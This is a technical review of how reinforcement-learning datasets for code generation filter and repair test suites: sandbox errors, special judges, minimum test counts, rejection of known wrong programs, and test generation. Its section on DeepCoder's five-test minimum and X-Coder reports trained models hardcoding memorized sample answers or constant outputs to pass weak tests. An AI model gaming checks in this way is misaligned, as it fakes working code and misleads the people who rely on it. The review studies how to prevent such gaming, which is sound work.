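A strict time limit rejects sound problems whose reference solution runs slowly in the sandbox. These tend to be the problems with large inputs, which catch slow algorithms. A generous limit, such as GURU's 30 seconds, keeps those problems but also lets some slow programs pass, since the original contest may have allowed only two seconds.

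Some failures come from the sandbox rather than the problem. Liu and Zhang ran into timeouts and operating system errors in several sandboxes. They tried code execution servers, paid services and Python in Docker containers before settling on firejail, a Linux tool that restricts what a program can access. Docker was generally reliable but ran only about 20 programs per second on 192 processor cores. Liu and Zhang call these timeouts and errors false positives, but in this report a correct program that fails this way is a false negative.

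He, Liu and colleagues had similar trouble. Their first sandbox combined asynchronous testing with pools of processes, and it could crash and return wrong verdicts, so they switched to plain multiprocessing. Some model-written programs also kept taking more memory, so they stopped any test process that used over 50 GB. When they compared their sandbox with the one from PRIME, another open reinforcement learning project, PRIME's occasionally failed correct solutions.

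Rare faults add up under the all-or-nothing reward. If one test run in a thousand fails at random, a correct program has a 9.5% chance of getting no reward with 100 tests, compared with 1.5% with 15. The reference check can easily miss these faults if it runs one solution per problem on a lightly loaded machine, and many failures may then appear when thousands of rollouts compete for the same processors. Running the check several times under the load expected in training would be more informative.

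### Problems with several right answers

The reference check is also unreliable for problems with more than one right answer. He, Choi and colleagues describe problems that ask for a set, with its elements in any order, and problems that ask for any sequence of operations with the desired effect. They call these cases rarer, but 25.4% of the problems in HardTests need a special judge.

For those problems, GPT-4o wrote a function that takes the input and two outputs and decides whether the outputs are equivalent. If the output is a set, the function can ignore the order. If it is a sequence of operations, the function has to do more, such as carry out the operations and check the result, because two correct answers may have nothing in common. The function can also be wrong. If it is too lenient, it creates false positives, and if it is too strict, it brings back the false negatives it was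 supposed to prevent.

HardTests also uses the special judge when it produces the expected outputs. It runs up to eight human-written solutions per problem and accepts the outputs if two solutions give equivalent answers on more than 90% of the inputs. Without the special judge, two correct solutions could appear to disagree, and the problem would be dropped.

This can happen in an ordinary reference check if one accepted solution prints 1 for the earlier input `7 7 2`, matching the stored answer, and another prints 2. If the project runs only the first listed solution, whether the problem stays depends on the order of the list. If the project keeps the problem when any solution passes, training penalizes every model-written program that prints 2. If it requires all solutions to pass, it removes the problem, which is unfortunate but does no harm.

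The Skywork-OR1 sandbox can't handle problems with several valid outputs for one input, which He, Liu and colleagues say are common. Their filter removes these problems only when the original solution prints a different answer from the stored one. AceReason-Nemotron excludes all problems that need a special judge.

### Why weak tests pass the check

Running the reference solution doesn't detect weak tests, because a correct program passes both weak and strong test suites. In the largest-number example, the correct program passes the two original tests, so the check keeps the problem and the faulty program can still earn a reward. Running more correct programs wouldn't help, since their results don't show which incorrect programs the tests would accept.

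Filtering with this check can make a dataset look weaker by the usual measure, the average share of wrong programs that pass the tests. Removing the CodeContests problems whose tests reject nearly every program would raise that average, even though the remaining tests would be the same as before.

The check also favours short test suites, because each additional test is another chance for a wrong expected output or a timeout. If each test independently had a 0.5% chance of failing the reference solution, a problem with two tests would pass the check 99% of the time, but one with 200 tests only 37%. Real faults tend to cluster in particular problems, so the difference is probably smaller in practice. Still, a project that filters only in this way can end up with a larger proportion of problems with few tests than it started with.

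## Requiring a minimum number of tests per problem

A problem with only one or two tests easily passes the reference check, but wrong programs can also pass so few tests. The simplest remedy is to drop every problem with too few tests. This needs no extra solutions and almost no computing time, but it uses the number of tests as a measure of their strength.

### DeepCoder's minimum of five

For DeepCoder, Luo and colleagues kept only problems with at least five unit tests because they had found that, on problems with fewer tests, the model tended to recognize common tests and print memorized answers. In the largest-number example, such a program would print 8 for the input `3 8 5` and 7 for `7 2` without comparing any numbers.

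A problem's prompt may include some of its tests, even though the model isn't given the test suite during training. Problem statements usually include an example or two, and public datasets often use the same examples as tests. Li, Fu and colleagues found that most APPS problems had no other tests, so the prompts for those problems contain every answer that the reward checks. Most of DeepCoder's problems come from SYNTHETIC-1, a dataset that the company Prime Intellect (2025) compiled from APPS, CodeContests, Codeforces and TACO, so DeepCoder probably inherited some of these small test suites.

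Luo and colleagues devote one sentence to the finding. They give no example of a program that printed memorized answers, no count of how often this happened, and no comparison with a run that used a different minimum. They released their training logs, but their announcement cites no episodes from them. Agentica's model card gives the dataset's size but adds no detail about the rule. The choice of five over three or ten is therefore based on the team's experience.

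*X-Coder* (2026), which trains a model on synthetic contest problems, gives better evidence that models do this. It examines 700 of the trained model's rollouts on LiveCodeBench, four for each of 175 problems. In 56 of them, the program contained memorized sample inputs and outputs, and in four others it printed a constant or a similarly crude guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed the hidden tests, which the model hadn't memorized. The other one passed because it also contained a correct general algorithm.

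In principle, one hidden test with a hard-to-guess answer would be enough to reject a program that stores only the example answers. Problems with easily guessed answers need more tests. Suppose a yes-or-no problem has five tests, two of which are printed in the statement. A program that stores those two answers and prints "YES" for everything else passes if the other three answers are all "YES", which happens one time in eight if both answers are equally likely. With 15 tests, the chance falls to one in 8,192.

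### How the reward makes use of the tests

A minimum number of tests would be much less effective if programs earned partial credit. If passing K of N tests earned K/N, a program that stored the answers to two of five tests would earn 0.4. GRPO can turn even that reward into a large advantage. Suppose seven of eight rollouts earn 0 and the eighth earns 0.4. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.132, so the eighth rollout's advantage is 0.35 / 0.132, or about +2.65. A single fully correct program among seven failures would get the same advantage. Under DeepCoder's all-or-nothing rule, all eight rollouts would earn 0 and the group would produce no update.

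*X-Coder* gives partial credit to limit the effect of wrong expected outputs, which the researchers estimate occur in 5.27% of their tests. If those errors were independent, only 76% of five-test suites and 44% of 15-test suites would be free of them, and a correct program would earn nothing on the rest under an all-or-nothing rule. With partial credit, one wrong output among 15 lowers its reward only to 0.93. All eight rollouts for a problem also face the same tests, so an error that lowers all their rewards equally cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't help when an error affects only some solutions.

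Partial credit is therefore easier to justify for synthetic tests with many wrong outputs than for tests that a correct solution has already passed. The all-or-nothing rule is still common. The GURU dataset uses it, and so does *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) for programming problems with up to 50 tests each.

DeepCoder also runs only the 15 tests with the longest inputs, which changes nothing for problems with 15 tests or fewer, including all those just above the minimum. For larger suites, this usefully removes most of the examples printed in the problem statement from the reward, since they tend to be short. But ranking by length selects the same tests every time, apart from ties, so training can reward a bug throughout if only a discarded test would expose it. Drawing 15 of 200 tests at random each time would include that test in 7.5% of draws.

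### What the number of tests can guarantee

A simple model shows how much protection five tests offer. Suppose that each test has a probability *p* of exposing a particular bug, independently of the other tests. The bug then survives *n* tests with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Chance that one test exposes the bug | 2 tests | 5 tests | 15 tests | 50 tests | 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 0.5% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
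| 10% | 81% | 59% | 21% | 0.5% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 86% | 61% | 13% |

If 30% of tests expose a bug, five tests are much more likely to catch it than two, and 15 will nearly always catch it. The improvement is gradual, with no jump at five, since four tests miss the bug 24% of the time and five miss it 17% of the time. If only 1% of tests expose a bug, the minimum hardly matters, because catching it with 95% probability would take 299 tests.

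Real wrong programs have a mixture of common and rare bugs, so extra tests help less than the first row suggests. If half the wrong programs had a bug that appeared on 30% of inputs and half had one that appeared on 1%, 56% would pass five tests and 43% would still pass 15. Nearly all the programs that passed 15 tests would have the rarer bug.

Independence is also too generous an assumption, because tests from one source tend to resemble each other. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* adjusts for this with an effective number of tests. If ρ is the average correlation between two tests' success at exposing a bug, then *n* tests are worth about

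$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so the chance of catching the bug levels off at about 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/ρ). With *p* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, five tests miss the bug 37% of the time and 15 miss it 24% of the time. Even an unlimited number would miss it 17% of the time, as often as five independent tests.

The experiment covered 1,840 recent problems from AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder, with an average of about 37 incorrect human submissions each. With more random inputs, the share of wrong programs caught rose quickly at first, then flattened out below 100%. With 50 random inputs per problem, only 23.36% of the AtCoder suites rejected every known wrong submission. This standard is strict, since a suite with an independent 96% chance of catching each of 37 wrong programs would catch all of them only 22% of the time. Simple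 hints from human solutions, such as boundary values, raised the AtCoder figure to 27.95% with the same number of tests.

The flattening fits the formula, but correlation alone doesn't necessarily create a ceiling. Suppose some problems have tests that often expose bugs and others have tests that rarely do, but every test has some chance. Results within a problem would be correlated across the dataset, yet enough tests would eventually catch every bug. A firm ceiling appears when the method for writing tests never produces the kind of input needed to expose a bug.

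Slow algorithms are the clearest case. The double loop that He, Choi and colleagues describe needs only 45 multiplications on a list of ten numbers, too few to make it time out. If every test has ten numbers, *p* is 0, and 500 tests are no more likely to reject the loop than five.

Test counts are also hard to compare between datasets, because a "test" has no standard size. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many datasets store several input and output examples together as one test. A problem with two such tests could have thousands of cases and still fall below DeepCoder's minimum, which five tests with one tiny case each would meet.

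A minimum of five tests can exclude problems whose only tests are the examples printed in the statement, if there are fewer than five. It should also reduce, on average, the number of common bugs that go undetected. It doesn't ensure that the tests catch rare bugs or slow programs, or that any particular problem is well tested.

### Whether longer inputs are a better guide

Slow programs like the double loop can pass any number of tests with short inputs, but a few long inputs can expose them. Tests written by language models often lack long inputs. *rStar-Coder* (2025), which builds a large dataset of contest problems with verified tests, found that models asked directly for test inputs tended to produce small and simple ones. Its three-step generation method produced larger and more varied inputs.

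The longest inputs are still not always the hardest, and for some bugs they are the worst tests. The faulty largest-number program, for example, fails only when every number is negative. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, a list of three exposes the bug one time in eight, but a list of ten exposes it only one time in 1,024. Fifteen lists of three would miss it 13% of the time, and 15 lists of ten would miss it almost 99% of the time.

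Input length can also be a poor guide to whether a test will catch slow programs. When one test contains many separate cases, a long input may consist of thousands of tiny ones, none of which would slow down an inefficient algorithm. Even a single large case may have the wrong structure, like the random rows of squares on which Qwen 14B's slow program finished quickly. If a dataset has only the tests that Codeforces displays, the longest input is just a few hundred characters.

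Unlike DeepCoder, which favors large inputs, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* excludes samples with excessively large inputs from its GURU dataset because they can make the reward unreliable when many processes run at once. This may keep the sandbox stable, but it probably removes some of the problems that are best at exposing slow programs.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* describes a more direct way to decide which large inputs are safe to use. Its tests are deliberately large, to reward fast programs. The pipeline runs many correct solutions on each generated test and removes the test if more than 20% of them exceed the time limit. It then removes tests on which more than 40% of the solutions crash or print a wrong output. The first step can delete at most 25% of a problem's generated tests and the second at most 30% of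 the remainder, so at least 52.5% survive. These caps limit how much a test suite can shrink without setting a fixed minimum, but they can force the pipeline to keep some bad tests.

Input length is thus a better guide than the number of tests to whether a test set will catch slow programs, but a poor guide to whether it covers small, awkward cases. *rStar-Coder* argues that test inputs should span a wide range of difficulty, which suggests mixing sizes. DeepCoder could have run the ten longest and five shortest inputs without adding test runs per program, although some of the shortest would have been examples printed in the problem statement. Luo and colleagues did not publish a comparison of their selection with a mixed or random one.

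### Thresholds in other datasets and recipes

CodeContests already required at least five tests per problem in its validation and test sets in 2022, counting only hidden and generated tests. DeepCoder's stated rule has the same minimum but does not exclude the examples printed in the problem statement.

*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), which introduces a training method called Archer, uses a rule closer to that of CodeContests. The researchers combined problems from DeepCoder, CodeContests and Codeforces. They removed the examples printed in the problem statements from the test suites, then discarded problems with fewer than five tests, because such problems are more prone to false positives. A problem with five tests, two of them printed in the statement, would satisfy DeepCoder's rule but not this one. Removing the examples prevents tests whose answers are in the prompt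 from counting toward the minimum, though it doesn't make the remaining tests stronger. Four further filtering steps left 6,753 problems.

Ruan and colleagues also require at least five tests per problem, but they apply this minimum after pruning the test suite. Their pipeline starts with 30,437 problems from five public datasets, and GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each problem and writes about 20 tests for it. Eight models then write a total of 64 solutions per problem. The pipeline removes any test that fewer than 10% of the solutions pass, since such a test is likely to be wrong. If several tests pass and fail exactly the same solutions, it keeps at most five of them. It drops a problem if fewer than five tests remain or if more than 60 of the 64 solutions pass every test.

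At the first count, 18,803 problems met these conditions, with an average of 10.76 tests each. Even these problems had therefore lost nearly half of their roughly 20 tests to pruning, so a raw count can greatly overstate how many useful tests a problem has. After three rounds of writing more tests, 21,642 problems qualified, with an average of 35.04 tests each. The five tests a problem needs could still all separate the solutions in the same way, so this minimum doesn't guarantee variety either.

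| Project | Stated minimum | Stated reason | Problems left after all filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 5 tests | With fewer, the model tends to print memorized answers | about 24,000 |
| Archer | 5 tests, after removing examples printed in the statement | Problems with fewer are more prone to false positives | 6,753 |
| EvolveCoder | 5 tests, after removing unreliable and redundant ones | To keep suites small but informative | 21,642 |

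None of these three projects reports how many problems the minimum alone removed. EvolveCoder lost 8,795 of its 30,437 starting problems, or 29%, but that total includes problems that nearly all sampled solutions solved.

Some later datasets keep the rule. GURU reuses the SYNTHETIC-1 and LiveCodeBench problems that had already passed DeepCoder's filters, and these make up roughly half of its coding problems before its own filtering. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on a later Prime Intellect model, describes a coding environment inspired by DeepCoder that has 8,600 problems and runs up to 15 tests on each. This maximum limits the computation needed to check a program but doesn't exclude problems with few tests. If a sandbox fails, the system leaves the affected rollout out of the update so that the model isn't penalized for an infrastructure fault.

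Some minimums outside training data are higher. *RepoZero* (2026), a benchmark in which models write whole code repositories, removes tests that crash or give different outputs from one run to the next, then discards any sample with fewer than ten valid tests. A benchmark can use a stricter rule more easily than a training set because it needs far fewer problems.

Other projects describe the tests they require without setting a minimum number. For Skywork-OR1, He, Liu and colleagues exclude coding problems "without comprehensive test cases", but none of the processing steps they list measures comprehensiveness, and a problem with two intact tests could pass them all. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which builds on the AceReason-Nemotron data, excludes problems whose tests don't sufficiently cover edge and corner cases. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*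 (2026) starts with 4,000 problems that have "reliable executable test cases" and uses 2,847 of them for reinforcement learning.

The coverage and reliability of tests matter more for training than their number. But another team can reproduce DeepCoder's five-test minimum exactly, while it would have to guess how Skywork AI or NVIDIA judged a borderline test suite. Chen and colleagues also name no minimum for AceReason-Nemotron. They exclude problems whose tests let wrong programs pass, and they found that wrong programs could still pass tests in DeepCoder's data despite its minimum.

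## Removing problems whose tests accept known wrong programs

A more direct check for weak tests is to run programs already known to be wrong. The project runs several of them on each problem's tests and drops the problem if any passes.

In the largest-number example, the program that starts with 0 as its maximum is a known wrong program. Five tests with only positive numbers would meet DeepCoder's minimum, but both this program and the correct one would pass them all, so this check would remove the problem.

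Projects still need the reference check. If a misprint in an expected output makes every program fail, no wrong program passes and the test suite looks perfect. The thousands of CodeContests problems whose tests reject nearly everything would do very well if projects only checked that wrong programs fail.

### Where the wrong programs come from

Contest sites are the obvious source of known wrong programs, because they have already judged their users' submissions. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) uses 200 rejected Codeforces submissions per problem, 100,000 in total. For each one, Codeforces gives the type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a timeout, and the number of the test where it occurred. Programs that fail on a late test are more useful for this check because they tend to have subtler bugs, whereas almost any test suite catches a program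 that fails the first example.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* describes another way to find programs with subtle bugs. The researchers paired each user's correct solution with the last incorrect one that user submitted before it. They used these pairs to write new tests, but the incorrect programs could also be used to filter out problems with weak tests, because many of them are probably one small fix away from being correct.

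Human submissions can't reveal bugs that the site's own judge misses. According to *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an earlier audit found that AtCoder's official tests accepted many buggy submissions. Those submissions count as correct, so they are missing from the set of known wrong programs.

Failed model outputs are closer to what the model will write in training, but they are harder to label. The dataset's own tests can't provide the labels, because the project is looking for wrong programs that pass those tests. It needs a stricter judge, such as the official tests. *VIBEPASS* (2026), a benchmark based on LiveCodeBench problems, labels a program buggy if it fails at least one official test. About 65% of its buggy programs passed more than 40% of the official tests, so a small test suite could easily miss some of them. *VIBEPASS* also doubled the sites' time limits, so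 it labels fewer slow programs buggy than the original limits would have.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* found that mistakes by language models cluster tightly and are much less varied than human mistakes. A hundred failed rollouts may therefore contain only a handful of different bugs.

If a project has neither submissions nor labelled model outputs, it can make wrong programs by altering a correct one, for example by changing `<` to `<=` or starting a loop one step late. Software engineering datasets already do this. *Nemotron-Cascade* draws on SWE-Smith, which has 50,000 repair tasks made by automatically inserting bugs into code from 128 GitHub repositories.

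Small edits are good at exposing missing boundary cases, but they usually keep the original algorithm, so they rarely produce a program that is far too slow or that misreads the problem. Some edits don't introduce a bug. For example, the largest-number program still prints the right answer if it replaces its maximum when the next number is greater than or equal to it, instead of strictly greater. A filter that counts this program as wrong will discard a good problem.

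Asking a model to make mistakes on purpose may not work well either. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, to use as training data for a reward model, was unsuccessful. Those prompts were not specifically about programming, so the result is only weak evidence for coding problems.

### AceReason-Nemotron's sources and rules

Chen and colleagues began by avoiding the usual datasets. In their view, most open coding datasets, including TACO and APPS, have noisy problem statements, duplicated problems and weak tests written by language models. They collected problems from sites such as AtCoder, LeetCode and Aizu, which they describe as having strong public tests. They then removed:

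- problems with several right answers and interactive problems, which need a special judge or another external tool
- problems where images in the statement make it hard to understand
- problems with incorrect tests or no reference solution
- problems whose weak tests let wrong programs pass

They also excluded duplicates, problems that need a site's own code template, and anything released after August 1, 2024, to keep evaluation problems out of the training data. The final set of 8,520 problems also omits those that DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve in eight attempts.

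Only the rule about weak tests targets false positives. Chen and colleagues don't say where the wrong programs came from, how many they ran per problem, or whether one passing program was enough to remove a problem. They also don't report how many problems each rule removed. They say they "curated strong testcases" for edge cases and extreme inputs, which could mean they selected good test suites or wrote new tests.

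Chen and colleagues found wrong programs that passed DeepCoder's tests but failed the official ones, so they may have checked their own problems in the same way. This check only works if the dataset's tests are weaker than the official tests. If a problem already comes with the full official suite, every program that the site rejected should fail again, unless the time limits or sandboxes differ. For those problems, the choice of source probably kept out more weak tests than the filter did.

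That choice is now harder to copy. AtCoder stopped publishing tests for new contests in December 2024, according to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*. Chen and colleagues' cutoff date was before the change, but anyone who wants recent AtCoder problems has to find tests elsewhere or write them. Chen and colleagues said in 2025 that they would release their dataset, which would let others run their own wrong programs on its tests.

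NVIDIA's later reports don't fill in the missing details. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reuses the same reinforcement learning data. Its researchers still call training on code "noisier" than on mathematics because false positives and false negatives are more common, so they evidently don't think the filters removed all the errors. They do use prompts from TACO and APPS for supervised training, where the model imitates DeepSeek-R1's answers and weak tests can't produce a false reward.

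According to *Nemotron-Cascade*, the AceReason-Nemotron coding data it builds on came mainly from open datasets, including TACO, APPS and DeepCoder. This contradicts the AceReason-Nemotron paper. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the *Nemotron-Cascade* data as problems from sites such as AtCoder, Codeforces and Aizu, with robust tests. The descriptions may partly overlap, since APPS and TACO contain problems copied from contest sites, but it's unclear from them which tests NVIDIA used. *Nemotron-Cascade*'s final set has about 9,800 problems, so it can't simply be a filtered version of AceReason-Nemotron's 8,520.

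The weak-test rule also changed. *Nemotron-Cascade* requires only sufficient test coverage, which someone could judge without running a single wrong program.

Later recipes also filter by solve rate, which removes some weak test suites as a side effect. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* drops problems that GPT-OSS-120B solves in all eight attempts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe that takes 9,393 of its coding problems from a Nemotron competitive programming set, drops problems that its starting model solves in all four attempts, as well as problems with no tests. These filters will probably remove a problem whose tests accept nearly every program, since all the attempts are likely to pass, but they will probably keep a hard problem whose tests accept only an occasional wrong program.

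### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a project runs *k* wrong programs on a problem's tests and none passes. If the tests accept a share *f* of all wrong programs, the chance of this result is

$$(1-f)^k$$

The largest *f* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for *f* gives

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

If a problem's tests reject all 100 wrong programs tried, up to about 3% of wrong programs could still pass. Medical researchers use the same approximation, called the rule of three, when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using it for samples of more than 30 and asking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects.

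The table gives the exact limit for several values of *k*. The last two columns use the earlier formula to convert this limit into the largest share of passing programs that could be wrong, assuming every correct program passes.

| Wrong programs tried, with none passing | Wrong programs that could still pass | Passing programs that could be wrong, if half of all programs are right | The same, if 5% are right |
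|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 31% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 21% | 83% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9% | 64% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 36% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 16% |

These are upper limits, and many test suites that pass the check will be much better. Still, ten wrong programs are too few to rule out a very weak suite. If the tests accept 10% of wrong programs, the problem has a 35% chance of passing a check with ten programs and a 4% chance with 30. On problems that the model rarely solves, a third of the rewards could still go to wrong answers even after a check with 100 wrong programs.

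The calculation also assumes that the *k* programs are a random sample of the wrong programs the model will write. Human submissions don't meet this assumption. In He, Choi and colleagues' comparison, only about 15% of wrong human submissions were too slow, against 30% of wrong model-written programs. Suppose a problem's tests have only small inputs, so they catch every wrong answer but no slow program. The filter would keep this problem if none of the *k* programs were slow, which has a 20% chance of happening with ten wrong human submissions but only a 3% chance with ten wrong model-written programs. If the problem were kept after testing ten programs, the limit in the table would be 26%, but 30% of the model's wrong programs would pass.

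Using the model's own failures fixes that mismatch, but those failures repeat some of the same mistakes. If 100 failed rollouts contain only five different mistakes, the limit may be closer to the table's 45% for five programs than to its 3% for 100. The model also changes during training. GRPO reinforces any wrong program that passes, so later rollouts may include more of the mistakes that the tests miss, and a sample taken before training can't show this.

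### How many wrong programs to tolerate

Using more wrong programs gives a better estimate, but a rule that drops a problem when even one of them passes will then remove many more problems. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* compares two sets of tests for the same 101 AtCoder problems. LiveCodeBench's tests caught 78.85% of the wrong human submissions, but only 19.61% of its test suites caught every wrong submission for their problem. The paper's stronger tests caught 93.44%, but only 30.39% of the suites caught every one. The rule would therefore have removed about 70% of the problems even with the stronger tests.

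*AetherCode* reports that its test suites accept all the correct submissions its researchers collected and reject all the wrong ones. This takes a lot of work and would be harder for a training set, which needs many more problems than a benchmark.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* gives the fullest account of a more tolerant rule, which drops a problem if more than 5% of the wrong programs pass its tests. The researchers, from Meta and two French institutions, used rejected Python submissions from CodeContests as the wrong programs and added new tests to each problem before applying the rule.

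In a sample of 257 problems, the original tests accepted an average of 8.27% of the wrong submissions per problem. The median was 0.60%, so the tests for at least half of the problems accepted at least one wrong program. Dropping every problem whose tests accepted a wrong program would therefore have removed at least half of the sample, while the 5% limit would have removed 81 problems, or 32%. On one problem, the original tests accepted 71% of 7,627 wrong submissions.

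The researchers calculate the 5% from the original pool of wrong submissions. Their pipeline also removes any submission that passes the improved tests, since its label is no longer reliable, so if they calculated the rate after that step, it would be 0% for every problem.

A percentage limit is stricter for obscure problems, which have fewer wrong submissions, than for popular ones. If a problem has fewer than 20 wrong submissions, a single pass exceeds the 5% limit, so none can pass. A problem with 1,000 wrong submissions can meet the limit even if dozens pass. The pipeline also requires only one wrong submission per problem. If the tests reject that submission, the problem meets the limit, but the tests could still accept up to 95% of wrong programs at the confidence level used in the table.

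After removing duplicates and poor problem statements, the researchers had 11,468 problems, of which 2,210 had correct Python solutions but no incorrect ones. They dropped all 2,210 because they couldn't check whether the tests accepted wrong programs. Some may have had excellent tests. Incorrect submissions in other languages might have saved some of these problems, but the researchers used only Python.

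They also warn that filtering too aggressively can leave mostly easy problems, whose original tests were already good enough. Hard problems often have many special cases, which give wrong programs more ways to pass the tests. On one problem the researchers judged hard, the original tests accepted 20.28% of the wrong submissions. Adding tests reduced this to 3.00%, below the 5% limit, so they could keep the problem.

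## Completing weak test suites instead of dropping problems

The filters described so far discard a whole problem when only its tests are at fault. If the problem has a correct solution, it needs only good inputs, because the solution can compute the expected outputs. Several projects have written new tests for such problems. According to Xu and colleagues, a useful test suite must accept the reference solution and reject plausible wrong programs.

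### The tests that Codeforces doesn't show

In its March 2025 update on Open-R1, Hugging Face described a "code verifiability crisis" in public datasets. It pointed in particular to Codeforces' display limit, which leaves datasets copied from the site with only the shorter, easier tests.

The dataset has only three of the 12 official tests for one 2017 problem, which asks for the number of ways to place casinos on a road map of up to 100,000 cities so that a traveller ends the journey happy. The three tests have two, three and four cities. A program that tries every placement has only 16 to check for four cities, so it passes all three tests quickly, but it would never finish on a map with 100,000 cities.

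Hugging Face took seven DeepSeek-R1 solutions, each to a different problem, that had passed all the public tests and submitted them to Codeforces, where all seven failed. This proves that even a strong model's solution can pass the public tests and still be wrong. But Hugging Face presents the seven as an example and doesn't explain how it chose them, so they can't support any estimate of the failure rate. Even if they were a random sample, up to 35% of such solutions could still be correct at 95% confidence. The failure rate can't be near 100% on all problems, since He, Choi and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-4o's passing programs were right on the easiest Codeforces problems.

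Other sites have the same difficulty. He, Choi and colleagues found that the human-written tests for 80% of the problems they studied were proprietary and impossible to scrape.

Hugging Face first looked for problems whose organizers publish every test. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary school students, does so under a permissive licence. Hugging Face processed the IOI problems from 2020 to 2024 and split each one into its official subtasks, which have their own input limits. It also released the checking programs and the code for running solutions, because many IOI problems need several programs to communicate.

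These tests need no repair, but the olympiad sets only six problems a year. Five years provide about 30, so a training set of thousands of problems has to come from other sources. Hugging Face used the 2024 problems to compare more than 40 models.

### How Open-R1 repaired its Codeforces data

The Codeforces dataset records which problems have incomplete tests. One column gives the number of tests in the official suite, which Hugging Face took from the number that accepted submissions had passed. Another contains the official tests that Codeforces displays in full, and a flag marks whether these make up the whole suite.

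According to its dataset card, Hugging Face used DeepSeek-R1 to write programs that generate awkward and maximum-size inputs for problems with truncated tests. It took the expected outputs from one correct human solution, then ran several other correct solutions and removed any test on which their outputs differed.

It also used incorrect human submissions that had passed several, and sometimes all, of the public tests. It ranked the new tests by how many of these submissions failed them and by input size. It kept the hardest tests and a random selection of easier ones, so that a model could earn intermediate rewards as it improved. The easier tests matter less when a program is rewarded only for passing every test, because it has to pass the hardest ones anyway.

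The casino problem gained 25 tests this way. A problem from the same contest whose input is just four integers needed none, because Codeforces displays all 18 of its official tests. A third problem, with 44 official tests, has truncated tests but no generated ones.

The card recommends no minimum number of new tests, and the wrong submissions only determine the order of those tests. A problem counts as verifiable even if it gained only one new test and that test catches none of the wrong submissions.

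About 30% of the problems accept more than one answer. Hugging Face found them by running correct human solutions and looking for outputs that differed from the stored ones. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote between 20 and 100 special judges for each of these problems, and Hugging Face tried them until one accepted the correct solutions' outputs. This protects against judges that are too strict, but a judge that accepted every output would also pass, and trying up to 100 candidates makes it more likely that one of them is such a judge.

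The full dataset has just over 10,000 problems, and the subset that Hugging Face calls "verifiable" has 8,760. To qualify, a problem must have either all its official tests or at least one generated test. At least three human solutions must also have passed the available official tests. The card doesn't separate the problems that were complete from the start from those that gained tests. For reinforcement learning, Hugging Face offers a version of this subset with two prompts per problem, one asking for Python and one for C++.

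Hugging Face also repaired some problem statements. Codeforces shows many formulas as images, which are lost in a text dataset, so it used a vision model to convert them to text. AceReason-Nemotron's rule about images might have removed some of these problems.

### How HardTestGen writes tests

HardTestGen, the method behind HardTests, combines GPT-4o with human-written solutions in six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the problem and a correct solution, then writes a validator, a function that checks whether an input obeys the problem's constraints. It may leave out constraints that would take too long to check. If the problem has several right answers, it also writes a special judge.
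2. It writes ten small inputs directly, modelled on the examples in the statement and no longer than 300 characters each.
3. It writes a generator of random inputs, which the pipeline runs 20 times. If the answers fall into categories, such as "Yes" and "No", it writes a generator for each category instead, and the pipeline runs each one ten times.
4. It lists inefficient or careless programs that somebody might write for the problem, and writes generators of inputs that should defeat them. The pipeline runs each of these ten times. GPT-4o can skip this step if large random inputs would be enough.
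5. The pipeline discards every input that the validator rejects.
6. It takes the expected outputs from human-written solutions, as described earlier, starting with those from the most reliable sources. If two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it keeps only the inputs on which they agree.

One example in the paper is a Codeforces problem that gives two numbers, *n* and *m*, each up to 500 million. The task is to find how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn *n* into *m*, or to print −1 if this is impossible. It's impossible for almost every random pair, so a program that always prints −1 would probably pass 20 random tests. GPT-4o therefore wrote one generator for possible pairs and another for impossible ones.

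It also wrote two generators aimed at likely mistakes. One combines an *n* of at most 5 with an *m* above 400 million, so a brute-force search has to try long chains of multiplications. The other sets *n* equal to *m*, so the right answer is 0.

This example also shows why the pipeline needs a validator. The generator for possible pairs keeps multiplying until *m* exceeds 500 million, unless it finishes earlier, so most of its inputs break the problem's rules.

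The 90% rule tolerates an occasional bug in a reference solution, but it can remove the most useful tests. Suppose one solution to the largest-number problem is correct, the other is the faulty program that starts at 0, and five of 100 inputs contain only negative numbers. The programs agree on 95 inputs, so the pipeline accepts those and discards the five that expose the bug. If both solutions had the bug, the pipeline would keep all 100 inputs and record five wrong outputs.

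Solutions that a contest site has accepted are unlikely to have such bugs, but some solutions come from elsewhere. He, Choi and colleagues rate the TACO solutions that pass TACO's own tests as moderately reliable and the rest as unreliable.

### Why HardTests shrank from 32,500 problems to 26,600

He, Choi and colleagues collected 47,136 problems. The first version of their paper, from 2025, reports 32,500 with high-quality tests, while the 2026 version, published at the ICLR conference, reports 26,600. According to the later version, 32,500 problems remained after removing those that had no reference solution or didn't use standard input and output. The pipeline then produced tests for 26,600 of them, or 81.9%. The first version gives the same success rate in its appendix, so the change looks like a correction to the headline figure, not a stricter filter.

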